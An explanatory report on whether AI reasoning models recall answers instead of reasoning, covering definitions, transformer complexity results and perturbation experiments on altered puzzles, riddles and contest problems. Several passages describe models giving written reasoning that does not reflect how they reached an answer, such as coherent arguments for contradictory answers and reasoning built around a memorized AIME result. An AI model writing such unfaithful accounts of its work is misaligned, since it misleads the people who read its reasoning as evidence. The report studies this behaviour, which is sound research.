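# Do AI Reasoning Models Recall Answers Instead of Working Them Out? The Evidence and How to Measure It

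## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. By late 2026 the leading systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all work this way, and they do better on hard questions than models that answer at once. Some researchers suspect that the written steps often aren't the analysis they appear to be, and that on complex tasks a model sometimes reproduces an answer, or a way of answering, from its training. This is hard to check from outside, partly because the everyday words for it ("memorizing", "reasoning", "really thinking") each have several meanings.

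### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public internet text up to May 2025, data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and data that the company generated itself. The model retains information from this text only in its parameters, and has no separate copy of the documents to consult later. What it retains ranges from general patterns of grammar and argument to passages it can reproduce word for word.

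To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling program picks one, and the computation runs again on the lengthened text. Each pass does a fixed amount of work, so a model that must answer immediately can do only limited calculation. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that models answered simple logic and arithmetic questions better when asked to "think step by step". The steps become part of the input to later passes, so they can hold partial results. These steps are called the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

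Reasoning models write such steps without being asked. Their developers train them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with showing, in January 2025, that this training alone can produce reasoning behaviour. The reward normally depends on the answer, so a model can earn it even if its steps had nothing to do with that answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that such training encourages models to write steps that reflect what they compute.

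Users meet all this as a product setting. In extended thinking, the model writes steps at length before it answers. On Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, users could switch it on or off, and developers gave it a fixed budget of tokens. With adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model determines for each request whether to think and for how long. The developer sets only an effort level, from low to max, and no level guarantees any thinking on a given request, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking*. The programmer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026 that the setting in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS is just a line in the model's instructions, such as "Reasoning: low", which the model has been trained to respond to.

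According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's overview for developers, users never see Claude's raw chain of thought. They see either a different model's summary of it or nothing, which matters to anyone who hopes to read the steps as evidence.

### Four forms of the claim

"It just recalled the answer" can mean four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the others.

The bluntest version of the claim is that the model writes no real analysis. In April 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic (username bcherny) discussed five transcripts from a user of the coding tool Claude Code on the forum Hacker News. The tool had invented a software version number, part of a code-revision identifier and a list of packages. Adaptive thinking had produced no reasoning on those turns, although the user had requested high effort, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Five transcripts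 are a small sample, and an invented version number isn't evidence of recall. The transcripts show that the model skipped the analysis, but not whether it relied on memory or guessed instead.

Verbatim recall is the reproduction of training text word for word, or nearly so. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The question asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Together with its answer, appeal to ignorance, it forms a textbook definition, and a model that was trained on that sentence can complete it from memory. A person would also have to recall the name, because it can't be derived from the question. On an analytical task, verbatim recall would produce an essay or a worked solution that follows a published one phrase by phrase.

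A model may also recall only the answer and write reasoning around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from the AIME, an American high school mathematics contest. The problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The probability is written as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the answer is m + n. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets, but then subtracted one for the empty set, which its method had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. In its last line, it added 27,903 and 32,768 and gave the result as 237. The true sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem, because 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128. Anthropic judged that the transcript suggested memorization, and its search of the training data found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written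 answers that its filters had missed. The model may instead have done a correct calculation that it didn't write down, but the leaked solutions make that the less likely explanation.

Finally, template recall is the use of a familiar method or type of answer without checking that it fits. Suppose an economics question describes a government that caps rents above what landlords already charge. The cap has no effect, but a model applying the template would write about shortages, because that is the textbook result of a rent cap. A solver can make the same mistake with a riddle in which a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays seven days and leaves on Friday, by answering that Friday is the name of his horse even though seven days after a Friday is another Friday. Template recall is probably the form that matters most in professional work, where many questions resemble published ones but few are exact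 copies.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues make the most explicit recent attempt to define the terms, distinguishing three ways of reaching a correct answer.

They define memorization as the capacity to retrieve a previously seen sequence of tokens with "near token-exact fidelity". It typically tolerates only small changes of wording. Comprehension is association between tokens that persists when the text is paraphrased. In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a model can choose "populated areas" because "people" and "populated" are associated, without a chain of steps. Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer.

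They define the last term, search, formally. From the input x, the system computes a state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, and it halts at the first state that passes a test H(x, s). This is a search because each choice of the next function f, and the moment of stopping, depend on the states reached so far, not merely because it has several steps.

Each of these boundaries is open to dispute. The definition of memorization is narrow. In the AIME transcript, only the number seems to have come from memory, while the surrounding text was new and partly wrong. "Comprehension" is an odd name for pattern completion, since the word ordinarily means understanding, and template recall would have to be classed under it. The definition of reasoning is also narrow. Someone who converts Fahrenheit to Celsius by subtracting 32, multiplying by five and dividing by nine goes through intermediate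 steps on which the answer depends, but does no searching, because the steps and their number are fixed in advance.

The categories also describe processes, but their examples are test questions, and a model can answer the same question by different processes. A model that has seen the official solutions can answer an AIME problem from memory, though Nwadike and colleagues list AIME problems among their examples of reasoning. They make this point themselves when they discuss contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data.

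Recall and reasoning can overlap. A student who remembers a theorem, checks that its conditions hold and applies it correctly is doing both, and no sensible definition should count the remembering against her. Nwadike and colleagues partly allow for this, since they treat comprehension as the base on which reasoning builds. Unlike a student who has memorized the answer, the student applying the theorem gives an answer that depends on the problem in front of her. If one of the theorem's conditions failed, she would notice and do something else. A workable definition of reasoning is therefore reaching an answer through intermediate steps that depend on the details of the problem, and on which the answer depends. Recall is producing a stored answer, text or method without working it out from the problem at hand.

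Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, would not draw a sharp line between recall and reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the written steps work like mumbling to jog one's memory, and their literal meaning may not matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He holds that the models reason as a human would, that a well-known set of critical results from Apple reflected a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that it is more productive to ask what the systems can do. Asking that is reasonable for a proof that a computer can check, but it helps less with a legal opinion or a market analysis, where the reader often can't verify the conclusion independently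 and wants to know whether the model based it on the case at hand.

### Why a right answer or a good argument settles little

If the right answer is 237, a model gets the same score whether it derives the number or remembers it, so we can't tell from the score which it did. Averaging over a thousand questions doesn't solve this, because even a high average may mix derived and remembered answers in unknown proportion.

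Nwadike and colleagues recommend reading the model's written reasoning and checking separately whether it is valid and whether it is faithful. Reasoning is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. Reasoning can pass either check and fail the other. In the divisor problem, the steps contained a mistake but the answer was right. In a transcript that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6, the model repeatedly worked out the area of a triangle as 24 but kept writing 48, complained about doing so, and finally answered 48. It had been rewarded for 48 during training because the answer key was wrong. Using a method that traces an output back to internal features of the model, Anthropic linked the 48 to a feature already active while the model was reading the problem. The memorized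 answer came from the reward stage of training rather than from a document, so searching only the training text could miss such cases.

Most unfaithful reasoning gives no such visible sign. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Some models answered Yes to both or No to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate reached 13% in models then in commercial use, and was lower, though never zero, in the most advanced ones. A reader who saw only one of the two arguments would have had little reason to suspect it. The paper's preliminary explanation is a bias towards Yes or No. The experiment does not show that the models recalled their answers, because a written argument looks the same whether it accompanies a biased guess or a remembered answer.

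### What recall and reasoning predict

If neither a model's answer nor its argument shows whether it recalled or reasoned, a researcher has to change something and observe the effect. The effect should differ depending on whether the model reasoned, recalled a stored answer, or recalled a template.

| Change | Stored answer | Familiar template | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail changes, and with it the correct answer | The old answer comes back | The old method comes back, right or wrong | The answer changes correctly |
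| The wording changes, the meaning stays | The answer may be lost | The answer usually survives | The answer survives |
| The problem is new | There is nothing to retrieve | Right where the template fits, wrong where it does not | Accuracy depends on difficulty, not on publication date |
| The written reasoning is removed | The answer survives | The choice of method survives; long calculations suffer | Accuracy falls where the steps were needed |

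*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the contrast in the top two rows to separate memorized answers from computed ones. When a model answers an altered problem with the answer to the familiar version, it makes an original-answer error, which is stronger evidence of recall than a drop in accuracy. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names in documents with fictitious ones and questioned nine models about the documents. All nine did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. Familiarity clearly helps these models, but a model can also do worse on unfamiliar material because the material is harder to keep track of.

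Testing a model on new problems rules out a stored answer, provided they really are new, but the model could still be using a memorized template. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school arithmetic problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The next problem of that type may require reasoning from the first model but can be "muscle memory" for the second, even though nobody has published that exact problem before.

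The results of removing a model's written reasoning are the easiest to misread, although this looks like the most direct test. A correct answer without written steps may come from recall or from unwritten computation inside the model. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have needed the steps either to work out the answer or to remember it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) considers a question about the early history of the band Oasis, whose answer is a Manchester club. Thinking could help a model infer the answer from related facts, or help it recall a stored fact that the question alone did not trigger. The paper argues that the second effect is the main one. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that asking four reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall of plain facts, though GPT-OSS-20B gained only about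 1% on two trivia tests. The same request did not improve the models' mathematics.

Outside testers also can't turn reasoning off on every model. Developers can switch it off entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models, according to documentation from the software company Docker, while o1 and o3-mini always reason internally. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject any request to disable thinking. Testers can only lower the effort level on those two models, which doesn't guarantee that the models do no reasoning.

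## What theory says recall and written reasoning can do

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Computer scientists have proved limits on what transformers can compute with and without written steps. These limits can help show whether a model could have worked out an answer, which is useful to know before asking whether it did.

### Why a single pass has a fixed depth

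A transformer is a stack of layers, and its developers fix the number of layers before training. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer below computed for each token, combines them across tokens, and passes new numbers up. A layer processes all the tokens at once, so a longer question gives the model more to compute in parallel but no more steps in sequence. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that the model has to produce a token and take it back in as input to get more sequential steps.

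Consider a puzzle that gives a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row and asks where each cup ends up. A person would track the arrangement one instruction at a time. In a study by He and colleagues, small transformers were trained on a version of this puzzle with 60 possible arrangements. Models that wrote down the current arrangement after every instruction solved lists of every length the researchers tried, up to 128. When the researchers erased those notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Models that had never learned to write notes could handle short lists, and extra layers let them handle somewhat longer ones, but all of them failed once the lists got long enough.

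Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers that write intermediate steps with a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape and can, given enough time, calculate anything an ordinary computer can. They proved that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in t(n) steps, where n is the length of the question, then some transformer can solve it by writing t(n) intermediate tokens, because each token can record one move of the machine.

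With no intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a very large number of simple units working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds. Little changes if the number of intermediate tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can follow processes like the rearranging of the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the input length. The claim that a model without written steps can't do all this depends on a standard but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes of problems these longer outputs make solvable.

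Imitating a Turing machine would be an inefficient way to sort a list, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach a stored item. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that three transformer variants can run textbook algorithms, including sorting and finding the shortest route through a network, at close to the algorithms' usual speed.

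All these proofs concern idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume, for example, that the model can attend exactly equally to some tokens while ignoring the rest, and that its numerical precision rises with the length of the text. A bigger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and training on web pages and contest problems may never produce them.

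### A stored table or a procedure

Some tasks have too many possible answers for a model to store, and multiplication is an example. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, which make about 8.1 × 10¹¹ ordered pairs, and each product takes up to 40 bits to record. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a complete table would fill about nine trillion parameters, or half as many if a × b and b × a shared an entry. The estimate is rough, because Morris and colleagues worked with random data and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. But all those products would also have to appear in the training data. If a model reliably multiplies six-digit numbers picked at random, it must be using a procedure. A procedure can need far fewer parameters than a table. For example,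 *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network that does long multiplication with 321 parameters when it works on a two-dimensional grid of digits instead of a line of text.

By contrast, a model can name the capital of Australia with just a lookup, because the world has only about 200 capitals and a model can easily store them.

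A model that multiplies without writing any steps may be calculating the products rather than recalling them. Multiplication lies within TC⁰, so a large enough transformer could in principle do it in one pass. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that does this with four-digit numbers. They first trained it on examples with all the working written out, then removed a few tokens of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The model got every product right, while one trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right. The researchers found that the successful model stored products of pairs of digits at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when it needed them. The other model had learned the three lowest-order digits of the answer and the highest-order one, but not those in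 between, which depend on many partial products and carries. A commercial system might also have sent the numbers to a calculator.

Most analytical work combines familiar steps in an order that depends on the problem, as when a lawyer writes an opinion. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) places the two processes at opposite ends of a spectrum. The researchers trained transformers on routes through artificial networks in which each step depended only on the last few. Some models saw as few as one in a hundred billion of the possible routes, yet could reproduce over 95% of them by joining steps they had learned separately. Most of these routes were new to the models, so joining the remembered steps counts as reasoning under the definition used here, provided the model picks the steps to fit the problem. The models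 could do this because the pattern was visible from one step to the next. They needed more examples when the researchers disguised the same routes so that the pattern was no longer visible in this way.

### Steps that carry a calculation without describing it

The proofs show that a model can use written tokens to calculate, but they don't require the tokens to describe the calculation to a reader. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the tokens encode a machine's moves, and any consistent code would work. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee" that a chain of thought means anything.

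In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small, 34-million-parameter model to solve puzzles after a row of dots instead of written steps. In 3SUM, the model has to decide whether any three strings of digits in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. On lists of 12 strings, the model with dots was always right, while a model that had to answer immediately scored 66%, which is close to guessing. In 2SUM-Transform, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the digits were encoded and the key came only at the end. It scored 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler (the question repeated, with dots in between) and 78.7% with neither.

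Both puzzles break down into many small sums that don't depend on one another, so the model can do a different sum at each dot. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, later proved that a transformer with enough filler can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. Dots give it room for more parallel work, but a token that is always a dot can't carry a result forward to the next step. The models also needed the right training, in which half of the examples showed the separate sums written out. Models that trained on dots alone did no better than models that answered immediately, and the same was true of most models whose written examples had steps that built on one another.

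The dots are therefore poor evidence that written reasoning contributes nothing when a reasoning model solves a contest problem. When He et al. erased the written reasoning of open models on two sets of competition math problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

Filler made no difference to commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but it helps some later ones. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. The model solved 45% with no written reasoning, 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, and 90.6% when it could reason at length. Filler may help only with arithmetic. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that two other large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, also compute while processing filler, and that its method read intermediate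 values from their internal activations with 80–95% accuracy.

Greenblatt had to assemble a new set of problems because the well-known ones gave suspicious results. On past AIME papers and two similar collections, Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of problems correctly with no written reasoning, and its accuracy was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that computes its answers in a single pass should do worse as problems get harder, but difficulty shouldn't matter much if the model is recalling the answers.

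### What the researchers disagree about

Before reasoning models appeared, Kambhampati (2024) argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models do approximate retrieval. In his account, a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from pieces of what it has seen, rather than fetching exact stored text as a database would, which is why it can produce both new text and errors. His evidence came from planning problems, such as how to stack blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block problems, but its performance collapsed when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions. Conventional planning programs had no trouble with the disguised problems, because the logic was the same.

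Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to written reasoning in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They speculate that the steps work as additions to the prompt, and that the model learns to produce whatever extra text makes a correct solution more likely. They have a stronger case that rewarding only the final answer puts no pressure on the steps to be valid. In their experiments with small maze-solving models, valid steps and correct answers were only loosely related.

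If a reasoning model kept its accuracy when the names changed, and on problems much longer than those in its training, that would be evidence against approximate retrieval. Kambhampati expects models to fail beyond some length, which he calls the inference horizon. But if "approximate" lets any new solution count as old pieces stitched together, no success could refute the hypothesis, not even solving a famous open problem. The renaming test is valuable because it checks a prediction by Kambhampati that could turn out wrong.

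Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine only that written reasoning improves results, that its text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed. None of this implies that models recall their answers. The small model with the dots, for example, computed its answers even though its text didn't show how. Greenblatt's scores support her first point, at least for competition mathematics. Her second point would be in doubt if changing a stated step reliably changed the answer in the way the new step implies. Her third would be in doubt if removing almost any sentence made the answers worse.

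Izmailov's doubt about whether reinforcement learning encourages faithful steps also depends on what training rewards. The complexity results suggest a limit to this doubt. On a problem too long for a single pass, a model can earn the reward reliably only if its tokens carry the calculation in some form or it has stored the answer. Training should therefore favour useful steps on such problems, though those steps may not be readable. If steps became more faithful during training that rewarded only answers, Izmailov's doubt would look misplaced.

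Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, cares less about the label than about whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably. Whether current models meet that standard is an open question. His laboratory published results similar to those in Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper, in which accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. A model that carried out a given algorithm correctly at ever greater lengths would be evidence against pessimism about what models can do. Failure on long problems is harder to interpret, because a model can follow the right algorithm, rather than recite, and still be unreliable. If it slips on average once in a thousand steps, it will complete a thousand-step problem without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A sudden drop in accuracy just past the lengths common in training would point more clearly to memorised patterns.

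Bubeck blames the Apple results on obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He would be wrong if GPT-5.5 or a later model collapsed in the same way under the same conditions. Success would be weaker evidence that he is right, because the puzzles have been public since 2025 and newer models may have trained on their solutions, so the test would need new puzzles. Success also wouldn't establish his further claim that the models reason as a human would. He told Quanta Magazine that anyone can look at the chain of thought behind one of OpenAI's mathematical proofs, but the company had released only a rewritten summary. Even the original text might have been part of the model's calculation without describing it.

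## Experiments that alter familiar problems

A well-known puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and they can't. For all of them to turn maroon, the purple and yellow groups would both have to reach zero, which would make them equal in size. But each meeting changes the difference between two groups by either zero or three, and purple and yellow start two apart, so they can never be equal. The other pairs start two and four apart, so the same argument rules out the other colours.

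*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changes the 13 to 15, so that there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. The answer is now yes, because the two groups can pair off and all turn maroon. This version should be easier for a model that reasons about the numbers, but a model that recalls the puzzle is likely to answer no.

### How the experiment works

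In these experiments, a researcher takes a problem the model already solves and edits a detail so that the correct answer changes. The researcher keeps the rest of the wording as close as possible to the original so that the problem still looks familiar. The researcher then gives the model each version in a separate conversation, preferably several times, and compares how often it answers each version correctly.

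Many earlier studies changed details of a problem without changing how to solve it. The best known, GSM-Symbolic (2024), changed the numbers in school arithmetic problems and added irrelevant remarks, and the scores of common models fell. It is now mainly of historical interest because, as Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, models such as GPT-4o already coped well with its changes.

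Malek and colleagues altered 97 puzzles that are common on the internet, making each one easier. All ten models did worse on the easier versions than on the originals. GPT-4o's score fell from 75% to 20%, and the score of o3, a reasoning model, fell from 88% to 74%.

In most experiments, a fall in accuracy is only weak evidence of recall, because the altered problem may be harder or unclearly worded, or the model may have made an ordinary mistake. Original-answer errors, in which the model gives the correct answer to the familiar version, are more informative. A model that makes a mistake while working on the altered problem could reach many different wrong answers, so if it keeps giving the original answer, the familiar version is the most likely source.

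This argument fails for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. The chameleon question is one of these, so researchers also have to read the model's working. Malek and colleagues had four annotators do this. The reasoning model o1 got 39 of the 97 easy puzzles wrong, and in 22 of those it reproduced the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but only because it repeated the old argument about differences and found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons ending up the same colour. It never mentioned that two equal groups can pair off. Accuracy can therefore understate template recall as well as overstate it.

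A model can also give the original problem's answer to an altered problem by making an easy mistake, without recalling it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the first and third speakers must each sit next to the second. The answer is now 1/36, because the second speaker must have the middle seat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. It may have recalled the original, but someone who had never seen the original could also get 1/12 by forgetting about the order. The model was right in ten of 20 attempts, and the researchers attributed three of the ten mistakes to memorization.

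Rewording the problem helps separate these explanations. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of their easy puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on the reworded puzzles than on the ones that resembled the originals. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. Since the logic was the same in both sets, the resemblance must have caused at least some of the errors.

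A researcher also needs to reword the original problem without changing its answer, because unfamiliar wording can lower accuracy on its own. *FormInv* (2026) reports results for nine models on reworded versions of 100 difficult theorems. Every model was at least 17% inconsistent, on the paper's measure, across wordings with the same meaning. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent. If an altered problem lowers accuracy no more than a paraphrase does, the change in the answer didn't cause the drop.

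Paraphrases can fail in the opposite way, by leaving the original recognizable. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models solved famous probability paradoxes almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the same problems were disguised. Some of the stronger models recognized the disguised problems and named the source. Several models also gave the classic advice to "switch" in a problem that only looked like the classic one.

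### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) applied the method to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a twin for each one that looks like a riddle but has no trick. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The usual explanation is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the twin, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

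Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, giving one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another model graded the answers, and a person checked a sample. All nine models did worse on the twins, averaging 50.7% correct compared with 84.9% on the genuine riddles. Of the wrong answers to twins, 90.8% relied on a trick or unusual reading, such as wordplay. This category is broader than original-answer errors, because a model might invent a new trick instead of repeating the old one. The high share of such answers fits template recall, in which the riddle format triggers a search for a clever answer.

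The researchers also gave the questions to 100 adults, six each, and excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. People showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the twins correctly, so the twins are easier for someone who hasn't seen them before. The models' lead on genuine riddles is less impressive than it looks, because the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training and the people had not.

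To check this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 reproduced only 3%. Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them. More capable models could simply be better at both, so the researchers also compared riddles while controlling for differences between models.

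They found that the better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the twin. An increase in recall of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the riddle and by 0.76 for the twin. For a model with an otherwise even chance, that means about 59% on the riddle and 43% on the twin. The effect is modest, but it's hard to explain without recall. If the riddle were merely easy or clearly written, the model should have done better on both versions.

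However, a model that has memorized a riddle won't necessarily repeat its answer when given the twin. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it got 86% of the twins right, while Opus got 35%.

For this report, the study's main limitation is that the researchers collected no answers with extended thinking from any of the nine models. They switched extended thinking off for Qwen3.5 because its long responses kept timing out. The models could write only a sentence of explanation. The study therefore shows what recent models do when they answer almost at once, but not whether they would have noticed the missing trick if they had written out their reasoning first.

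### What thinking changes

Several studies from 2025 did include thinking, and three of them allow a comparison of the same model, or two versions of it, with and without thinking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Model | Thinking | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 77 | 27 |
| RoR-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 80 | 25 |
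| RoR-Bench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Off | 74 | 21 |
| RoR-Bench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | On | 82 | 24 |
| MATH-Perturb, hard set | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Off | 88 | 67 |
| MATH-Perturb, hard set | Gemini 2.0 Flash | On | 92 | 78 |
| 64 puzzles made easier | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Off | 67 | 53 |
| 64 puzzles made easier | Gemini 2.0 Flash | On | 66 | 36 |

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, which has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level. Annotators had to change each original problem so that it needed a completely different solution, and replacing only the numbers didn't count. One original problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

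In RoR-Bench, thinking improved the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the familiar problems but made almost no difference on the altered ones, where Claude lost about two points and Gemini gained about two. The dedicated reasoning models did no better on the altered problems. DeepSeek R1 fell from 86% on the familiar versions to 23% on the altered ones, and o1 fell from 86% to 30%.

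Thinking helped more in MATH-Perturb. Huang and colleagues made two altered versions of 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American competition problems. In the simple set, the answer changes but the old method still works. In the hard set, the old method fails and the solver needs a more difficult one. The reasoning model o1-mini got 94% of the originals right, 95% of the simple set and 78% of the hard set. Its score on the simple set is good evidence that it wasn't relying on stored answers, because all the answers in that set had changed.

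The fall on the hard set is less clear evidence of memorization, since those problems are harder by design. The researchers therefore read a sample of 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) to memorization, and five (25%) of those made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was answering without extended thinking. These numbers are too small to show that the reasoning model was more prone to recall. Also, if a model makes fewer calculation mistakes, a larger share of its errors will have other causes.

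Malek and colleagues made 64 puzzles easier, and the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved about 11 fewer of them than the ordinary version. It also did worse on the reworded versions (48% against 70%), so recall can't be the whole explanation. More recent reasoning models did better, and o3 scored highest of all the models tested on the easier puzzles.

One reason for these mixed results is that the tests require different amounts of calculation. A hard competition problem requires a long calculation, and thinking gives the model room to do it. The car problem requires almost no calculation once the solver notices which way the cars are driving. Extra steps don't help there if the model uses them on the familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes this behaviour in a simple card-guessing problem, where reasoning models assumed a more complicated two-card game and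 solved that instead.

Nezhurina and colleagues varied only the small numbers in a problem, keeping its method and difficulty the same. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, the problem asks, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4, a model without extended thinking, was nearly always right with one pair of numbers and nearly always wrong with another. The models had no such trouble with simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are, so they could read the numbers and do the addition.

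To test reasoning models, the researchers used newer versions of the problem, about friends, colleagues and larger families, because the original was already public. DeepSeek R1 answered 59% of the questions about friends correctly. The largest conventional models averaged less than 20% across the newer versions. Reasoning training helped, but R1's accuracy still varied widely from one set of numbers to another. The accuracy of o3-mini and o1-preview varied much less, and both were right more than 70% of the time, although the researchers couldn't rule out contamination.

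These swings show that a model isn't applying one method consistently. They are weaker evidence of recall than errors in which the model gives the original problem's answer, because the question has no well-known answer for the model to repeat.

### Replacing the correct option

A program can alter multiple-choice questions automatically by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct option. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. After the program replaces Canberra, a model that picks the option most strongly associated with the question will probably choose Sydney.

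Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tested 16 models this way. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, and some widely used models did worse than random guessing. The recent reasoning models lost much less accuracy than the others, but model size predicted the drop poorly.

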